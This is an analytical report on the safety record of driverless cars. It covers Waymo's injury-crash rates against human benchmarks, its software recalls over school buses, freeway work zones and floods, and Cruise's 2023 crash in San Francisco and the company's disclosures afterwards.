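The reports are cumulative, so each one includes older driving. The bottom row is June's totals minus December's, which leaves the recent miles plus all of Atlanta's, some of which are older. Those miles had about 61 injury crashes, compared with 122 in December's total. Their crash rate is a little lower, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The benchmark also fell, so Waymo's advantage over human drivers barely changed.

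Cumulative mileage grew 38-fold between the first comparison and June 2026. If the injury rate had followed the power law with β = 0.6, it would have fallen by about three-quarters, and the cars would now have about 95% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%.

Waymo pools every software release in these figures. It says recent miles make up most of the total, and splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, objects that each release abruptly changes the risk an insurer covers. A pooled crash rate could stay level while one release made the cars less safe and the next fixed the problem.

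### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and his co-authors, who work with the insurance institute, checked Waymo's results by a different method in a July 2026 study. They started with the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, in which companies had filed 1,692 records, many of them duplicates, on 977 incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or involved no real crash, as well as two with no usable description, which left 736 incidents.

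They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymos drove about 50 million miles without a driver, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The 95% range is 60% to 75% lower.

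The next table sets the institute's results by city beside the injury reductions on Waymo's hub.

| City | Driverless miles to 2024 | Police-reportable crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference, Teoh and colleagues | Difference in injury crashes to June 2026, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
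| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 84% lower |

Austin's result means little because it rests on two crashes. San Francisco is the weakest of the three larger cities by the institute's count but the strongest by Waymo's. Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks. The institute compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo weights its benchmark towards those dense streets, where people crash more. Crash severity also matters, as the institute's own figures for San Francisco show 76% fewer injury crashes.

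Across all four cities, the institute counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. That is an 81% reduction, almost the same as on Waymo's hub. Both of the institute's rates are well under half of those on the hub, because the institute left out minor complaints and did not add unreported human crashes.

Two features weaken the study as an independent check. The mileage comes from Waymo, because the federal order does not require companies to report miles and no other company publishes enough of them. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons, but they decided for themselves which crashes to count.

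Waymo's crashes injure fewer people partly because many of its cars are empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the study's crashes, 31 had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human crashes in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed are also 82% below the benchmark.

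Another objection, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests, is that Waymo's figures would look less impressive beside new cars with modern driver assistance. Di Lillo and colleagues, including Waymo researchers, tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Comparing Waymo with newer cars therefore made only a small difference, although Waymo had just two injury claims.

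### Why the reduction has stayed level

Most of the reliability growth may have happened before the public service began, while safety drivers were catching the errors. Waymo says it holds every release to acceptance criteria, and if those criteria stayed the same, the crash rate would tend to stay the same too. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's test cars had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers, close to the 68% for the driverless fleet. However, safety drivers had prevented some of the test cars' crashes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

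Based on the institute's yearly figures, Waymo's system also seems to have kept improving somewhat after release. Its rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the rate for human drivers stayed near 4. Waymo's rate fell in both cities with enough driving to compare, from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. The overall 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could be due to chance.

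A different explanation is that other people cause most of the remaining crashes, so better software can't prevent them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the last four, fault was mixed or unclear.

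Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes to June 2026 shows the same pattern.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
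| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes are by far the largest group, at nearly half of Waymo's total of about 183, and Waymo's car is rarely the one that hits the other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the second difference could be due to chance. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones and those that follow an earlier collision, its overall reduction would rise only from 82% to about 89%. The overall reduction could therefore stay nearly level while Waymo's driving kept improving.

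One weakness of this explanation is that Waymo writes the crash descriptions, and their wording can mislead. Jang had a language model classify descriptions from the federal files and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes the contact data showed that the automated car had done the striking, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

A car hit from behind can also be partly at fault. In the incidents Understanding AI reviewed, nearly all of Waymo's likely mistakes were stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Another driver hit one Waymo after it stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. Injury counts also exclude dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as some of the faults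 around school buses and freeway work zones that Waymo later had to correct.

Expanding into harder cities could also hide progress, but only if the added difficulty affects the software more than it affects people, because the human benchmark rises too. Phoenix accounted for 56% of cumulative driverless miles at the end of 2024 and 34% by June 2026. In the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, people have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix.

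The changing mix of cities does not appear to have hidden much improvement between December and June. Over that half-year, the cumulative injury reduction rose by about half a percentage point or less in Phoenix and San Francisco, by about one point in Los Angeles and by more than three in Austin. However, Waymo may have moved into harder districts within each city, which could have hidden some improvement.

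The hub also does not adjust for the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter* finds that the automated fleet drives disproportionately late at night, when crash rates are higher. Human drivers who drove at the same times and places would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the overall population. A growing share of night driving could therefore hide some improvement too.

Changes of definition mainly affect the comparison with the earliest report. In October 2024, Waymo began weighting the human benchmark by location (Waymo, 2025). For data up to July of that year, this raised the benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with 0.70 injury crashes per million miles would be 76% below the old benchmark and 82% below the new one. Raising the benchmark for the first 7.1 million miles by the same 29% would turn that report's 80% reduction into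 more than 84%. If anything, the revision therefore makes the later reports look better relative to the first, so it doesn't hide any growth in the reduction.

In the same update, Waymo also began to count crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its injury total. The allowance for unreported human crashes makes a larger difference. Without it, the June 2026 benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

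Crashes caused by other drivers best explain why the line stayed level, because the pattern appears in Waymo's figures, the institute's study and the individual reports. The system's maturity before release probably explains why the advantage was so large from the start.

### Minor crashes in Los Angeles

Reports of minor crashes have fallen much faster. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026 so far. The number of crashes rose because the fleet grew. Los Angeles County had 69 in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in the part of 2026 covered by the article. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

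Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any amount of property damage. An amendment to the federal order then set a $1,000 threshold for crashes without injuries. Companies must still report damage below that amount if only one vehicle was involved or if the automated car struck something. They therefore no longer have to report minor bumps in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

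The newspaper does not say which area its rates cover or how it calculated them. Dividing its county totals by Waymo's driverless miles in Los Angeles gives about 14 crashes per million miles in 2024 and 6.7 in 2025. If the 2023 figure covers the same area, the rate fell by about three-quarters by 2024, before the rules changed. But the early rates are also doubtful because the crash counts may include cars with safety drivers, whose miles are missing from the total. Waymo drove only 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, so a few such crashes would have raised that year's rate sharply.

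The amendment could explain much of the later halving. In about 90% of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, the automated car was not the striking vehicle, so the new threshold would have applied to most of them. About two-fifths of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, and many of those probably caused less than $1,000 of damage. These figures don't show how much of the halving came from the amendment and how much from real improvement.

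Companies must report injury crashes under both versions of the order, so these crashes are a partial check on whether the steep fall in reports reflects safer cars. Waymo's cumulative rate of injury crashes in Los Angeles was 0.90 per million miles in December 2025 and 0.86 in June 2026. The fall in reports is therefore poor evidence that the cars became much less likely to hurt anyone. Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers after the amendment, because no human benchmark follows the same reporting rule.

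### Deaths and freeways

Waymo's record on serious injuries is already strong. The percentages on the hub imply three crashes with a serious or fatal injury in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count this small is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% range, just under nine, is about 85% below the human benchmark. The count did not rise between December and June. That may partly reflect a delay, because Waymo counts a crash in this group only after it obtains a police report confirming the injury.

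Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The fleet has now covered almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough if there were no deaths, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times lists a pile-up in San Francisco that killed one person, a motorcyclist who died after hitting a Waymo in Arizona, and a pedestrian killed in Dallas, a city the hub does not cover. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

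As a rough comparison, human drivers in the institute's study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. If the crashes in San Francisco and Arizona are the only two in the hub's cities, Waymo has had a third as many. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive. If the ratio held over twice the distance, with four fatal crashes against an expected 12, the chance of such a fleet having so few would drop below 1%. The fleet would cover that extra distance in about 16 months at the rate Waymo reported in its 170.7-million-mile update, which was more than 4 million miles a week.

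None of these results apply to freeways, which Waymo leaves out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the institute's study. Understanding AI describes an October 2025 crash that followed a routing error, which sent a Waymo not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Even on a city street, the crash would not count in Waymo's injury rate, because the hub includes only collisions in which something touches the Waymo.

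## Waymo's software fixes for school buses and freeway work zones

Two faults in Waymo's driving software barely affect its crash rates. Its cars drove past stopped school buses and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. When Waymo recalled its software for each fault, it reported no collisions. Both faults recurred after Waymo installed a fix. By Waymo's account, citations for passing school buses stopped about six months after the first known event. The freeway fault still had no remedy at the end of November 2026, more than seven months after the first recorded event.

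### A release that made cars pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo released a new version of its driverless software on 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known event of its kind.

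Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes the cause. Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In the August release, engineers changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo says the feature had not caused this before, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem. Every driverless car that ran the release had this regression.

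NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

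Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software keeps the car still while the bus's signals are active, even if the car seems to be in another vehicle's way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations dated from 25 September to 14 November.

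### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district reported five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, because the update didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. The 20th violation is harder to explain that way. The district had counted 19 violations by 19 November and 20 by 5 December, and a district employee said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* that the 20th citation came after Waymo had declared the problem fixed. On that evidence, a car committed a violation within 18 days of the update reaching the whole fleet. By mid-January the count was 24, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass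 School Buses*.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped on the morning of 12 January for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November hotfix could not have prevented the agent's mistake, which is a matter of operational readiness.

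The Atlanta reports suggest that the August release was not the only cause. The city's schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* The release cannot explain any cases that happened before it, but the newspaper does not date each case, so it is unclear how many did. In at least three of the six videos, a Waymo crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus, which looks more like overtaking a parked vehicle than clearing the way for another vehicle. Waymo's filing refers to "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that the cars had sometimes done it before the release.

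The two districts had reported 25 incidents by 19 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August fault. Some of the other 13 incidents may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. Most likely, the hotfix removed the fault that the August release had added but left older causes that produced fewer violations.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update. If its count includes the 25 that the two districts had already reported, at least 26 more must have happened after the update. Austin had reported only five of those by mid-January.

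Even if the fix worked, a majority of the incidents could have come after it, because the cars drove far more after it than before. Schools were in session for about 13 weeks between mid-August 2025 and the end of the rollout, and for about 35 weeks in the year that followed. The fleet's weekly mileage also roughly doubled, so the cars did about five times as much term-time driving after the fix. At an unchanged rate, about five-sixths of the incidents would have come after it. The rate fell by about four-fifths if the true share is 51%, but rose almost fourfold if it is 95%. Press reports of the query do not give the share, so it is not possible to tell from them whether the rate rose or fell.

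Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. Schools close for ten or eleven weeks in summer, so the cars had about 20 weeks in which they could meet school buses between the start of April and the announcement of the query on 9 November. The 95% upper limit on the citation rate for those weeks is 3/20, or 0.15 a week. In autumn 2025, Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week, for the August fault alone. If police and schools kept issuing citations in the same way, the rate fell by at least 90%, even though the fleet had grown.

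Waymo's answer is weak because it is based on citations, while NHTSA counts incidents. A citation requires a bus camera or a police officer to record the car, and someone to act on the recording. The 22 September 2025 event, which Waymo named as the first, led to no citation. Under Atlanta police policy, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law writes a report instead of a ticket, because the courts cannot process such a ticket. However, Waymo received the city's six school bus penalties by post. The answer also implies that citations continued for at least three months after the fix.

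Waymo also told Axios that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since five human drivers also passed the Austin bus that the Waymo passed on 12 January. The comparison is useful for judging the danger to children, but it doesn't show that the update fixed the defect.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The failures that led to its first freeway recall came five months later, and Waymo listed them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until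 it had better ways to learn of and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software gave more weight to avoiding another freeway hazard than to staying out of the work zone, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Better information about planned closures might have kept the Phoenix cars off the ramps, but it would not necessarily stop a car from steering between cones, because the software has to interpret the scene in front of the car to avoid doing that.

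Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. In the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo listed the remedy as still to come. In the amended report of 2 July, it said it had begun updating cars on 16 June, begun returning them to freeways on 25 June and updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, perhaps because most passengers regained the service later.

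The new software recognised freeway work zones better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations so staff could identify planned closures sooner and give more help to a car that had entered one.

This fault seems to have been in the software for years and to have become dangerous when Waymo extended the operating domain to freeways. The recalled systems date back to 17 March 2022, so one bad release does not explain it. NHTSA had already found cars entering construction zones during its first investigation of Waymo, from May 2024 to July 2025, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

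The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

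California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The cars still carry passengers on the state's surface streets. After the order, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The order is narrower than the department's 2023 action against Cruise, which suspended all of that company's driverless permits.

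Waymo responded faster in May than in November. In May, it stopped driving on freeways one day after the seven incursions. In November, the fleet was still using freeways four days after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame, and three more incidents took place that day.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems over how they handle closed freeway lanes. The company was still developing the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

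### Floods, a power cut and hand signals

*Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, in Roads & Bridges, counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth. Two more followed in November. Waymo's first two recalls, in 2024, concerned cars that misjudged the movement of towed vehicles or failed to avoid poles and similar objects. The table lists the other six.

| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | State of the fix |
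|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Complete by 26 December 2024 |
| 10 December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Complete on 17 November 2025, now under review |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on the operating domain from 20 April 2026, software still to come at filing |
| 17 June 2026 | Entered freeway work zones | 3,871 | Complete on 29 June 2026 |
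| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips, software still to come at filing |
| 19 November 2026 | Moved off after a police officer had signalled them to stop | 4,488 | Complete on 6 November 2026 |

In three of the six cases, Waymo had finished the software update before it filed the recall. It filed the barrier recall more than four months after the update, so the date of a recall is a poor guide to when the cars' software changed.

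The flood recall came after an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. According to CBS News, it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. The first limits therefore seem to have been too narrow.

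A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed another condition that Waymo's testing had evidently not prepared the system for. Cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. One emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. When dozens of cars stall at once, there may not be enough staff to help them all.

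AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* draws on the filing to describe the crash on 8 May 2026 that led to the hand-signal recall. An officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

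NHTSA also has an open investigation that has not led to a recall. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA recorded minor injuries to the child. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*.

### From detection to recurrence

A revision starts when someone notices a failure, and rare failures are hard to tell from isolated mistakes. Waymo's monitoring recorded the school-bus event of 22 September 2025, but engineers traced the cause only in October, after such events had become more frequent. The 13 freeway events in the June recall happened on three dates, seven of them on one day. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas one human driver's confusion does not make the next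 driver's more likely. These clusters violate the clean-record arithmetic's assumption that each mile is independent.

The next step is an interim limit on the operating domain. Waymo set one on the day of the San Antonio flood and one the day after the May incursions, but none for school buses. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and the company refused, according to CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas*. The citations that Waymo linked to the fault continued until 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. A limit during pick-up and drop-off times would probably have prevented some of them, but would have left passengers without cars twice a day.

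Waymo's filings on its software changes describe new priorities and better recognition, but they do not specify which changes came from retraining and which from rewriting a rule. The difference matters because engineers can check a written rule by reading it, but they have to test a network on examples, and cones can be laid out in many ways.

The filings contain very little information about validation. Waymo first installed the school-bus hotfix six days after deciding to issue it, although engineers had started work earlier in October. The company reported that validation succeeded but didn't describe the tests. It also tested its software with Austin's own school buses in December 2025, after updating its whole fleet.

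Six days of road driving was too little to show that the hotfix worked. At two million miles a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had dropped at all, the fleet would have needed to drive three times that distance without a citation, or about 3.6 million miles, which would take nearly two weeks during the school term. Showing a tenfold improvement would have taken about 36 million miles, also without a citation, or 18 weeks. A better calculation would use encounters with stopped buses instead of miles, but Waymo has not published that count in its recall filings.

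The school-bus update took only 12 days to reach every car, and the freeway update took 13. The next table shows how long each fix lasted before the same behaviour came back.

| Fix | First known event | Fix in place | Behaviour seen again | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus hotfix | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | By 5 December 2025 | 18 days at most |
| Freeway operating limits | 11 April 2026 | From 20 April 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 4 weeks at most |
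| Freeway software update | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Between 1 October and 5 November 2026 | 13 to 18 weeks |

The table tracks behaviour, so a problem that recurs may have a new cause. For example, a car may pass a school bus because a remote agent gave a wrong answer or because the software made a bad prediction.

### Fast updates and proven remedies

Waymo has the advantage of owning every car it recalled, so it can update the whole fleet without writing to owners and waiting for them to visit a dealer. When one car reveals a fault in Phoenix, Waymo can correct it in every city within weeks, and it can withdraw the fleet from a type of road within a day. In June the company stressed that it had restricted its freeway driving voluntarily and had told regulators itself. It also favours further talks on how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's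 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

The same system spreads mistakes just as quickly. Waymo recorded the first school-bus event within about a week of broadly deploying the August release, and by then the fault was on cars in several cities. An operator can reduce this risk by installing a release in stages and waiting between them, but a fault that appears once in a million miles may not show up in a small first group of cars.

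Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks Waymo has relied too much on quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he lists three hazards for which the company kept driving after a fix and then had more incidents: floods, school buses and work zones. He doubts that an operator can track every hazard well enough to steer a fleet around it. He also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system handles everything from sensors to driving, has made faults harder to correct. The answer is not in Waymo's recall filings.

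Koopman's argument is persuasive for the April freeway limits, which failed within four weeks. It is weaker for school buses, because the hotfix may have corrected the intended fault while other causes produced the later violations. But events since he wrote have strengthened his wider criticism. Waymo developed the June freeway update as a full software remedy while its cars were off the freeways, and the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

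A recall remedy counts as complete when every vehicle has received it. That is reasonable for a new brake part, which engineers can inspect and test against a specification. But installing new software in every car does not establish that a learned controller behaves differently. Evidence of that takes longer to gather, and Waymo returned to freeways in June 2026 before it had gathered much.

Under California's order, the department now decides, instead of Waymo, when the evidence is good enough for the company's driverless cars to return to freeways. Waymo must first show that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A few months of such testing without an incident would not be enough to show that the cars are reliable. If Waymo's filing lists every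 event, the June update went three months without a closed-lane incident before it failed.

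## Cruise and Uber: failures of the operating organisation

California's freeway order left most of Waymo's service running, but Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that competed with Waymo in San Francisco, lost all its driverless permits in the state in October 2023 and never resumed its public driverless service. Uber permanently stopped testing in Arizona after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Both companies corrected the software faults behind their crashes within months, but their parent companies gave up the businesses before they had finished fixing their organisational problems.

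### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise's takeover rate had fallen steeply in road tests. But according to Smart Cities Dive, complaints about stranded cars and erratic driving began almost as soon as its driverless service started in San Francisco in summer 2022. The cars also got in the way of emergency crews, which brought the company into conflict with the city's transport, fire and police departments.

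Two state agencies had to approve the service. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run cars without a safety driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge for rides. In August 2023, after contentious hearings, the commission allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and the department asked the company to halve its fleet.

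### The crash of 2 October 2023

Six weeks after that request, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, where a woman was walking across against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

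In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event | What the Cruise software did |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 seconds before | The woman crosses the car's lane | Predicted that she would be clear in time, and accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
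| 4.8 seconds before | She is moving into the Nissan's path | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not consider a collision between them |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Held its speed, and lost continuous track of her 0.9 seconds later |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Sped up slightly, although braking at once would have avoided her |
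| 0.25 seconds before | She is directly ahead | Registered an occupied space and commanded braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| Impact | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 seconds after | The car stops with her underneath | Began to pull over about 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 seconds after | A front wheel has been spinning against her legs | Detected the wheel slip and began to slow |
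| 8.8 seconds after | The car stops, having dragged her about 20 feet | Stayed where it was |

The software classified the collision using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before. It got the classification wrong because by then it was tracking the woman only intermittently, and the car's own body hid much of the area near the bumper from the lidar. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent attributed the second movement to three errors: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had made contact and where the car itself was. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop instead of driving on.

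Pulling over is meant to achieve what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. Clearing the lane makes sense after a light knock on the side, but with a person under the car, it caused severe further injuries, which the woman survived. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car might have travelled up to 100 feet if the wheel slip had not cut the manoeuvre short.

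No one at Cruise had time to intervene. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. Koopman thinks public anger over stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road so quickly.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, meaning that the system had worked as its engineers designed it. Safety engineers call a fault a functional insufficiency when every component works as intended but the design can't handle the situation. Checking the software against its specification would not reveal such a fault, because the specification doesn't cover the situation.

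### What Cruise told the authorities

A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called them. About 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team graded it a minor collision, based on what the remote staff had reported. Contractors who later reached the scene found blood and skin on the road, and two hours after the crash the team raised the grade to the most serious level. The inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote staff had seen (Fortune, 2024).

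Cruise had a written plan for responding to incidents, but staff set it aside because it took too much manual work. Their emergency meeting dealt almost entirely with press coverage, particularly reports that blamed Cruise for the Nissan's collision. At 3:45 a.m., a message on the company's chat system said plainly that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff intended to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In another meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, the video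 played properly and Cruise discussed the dragging. Journalists saw only a version of the video that left out the dragging.

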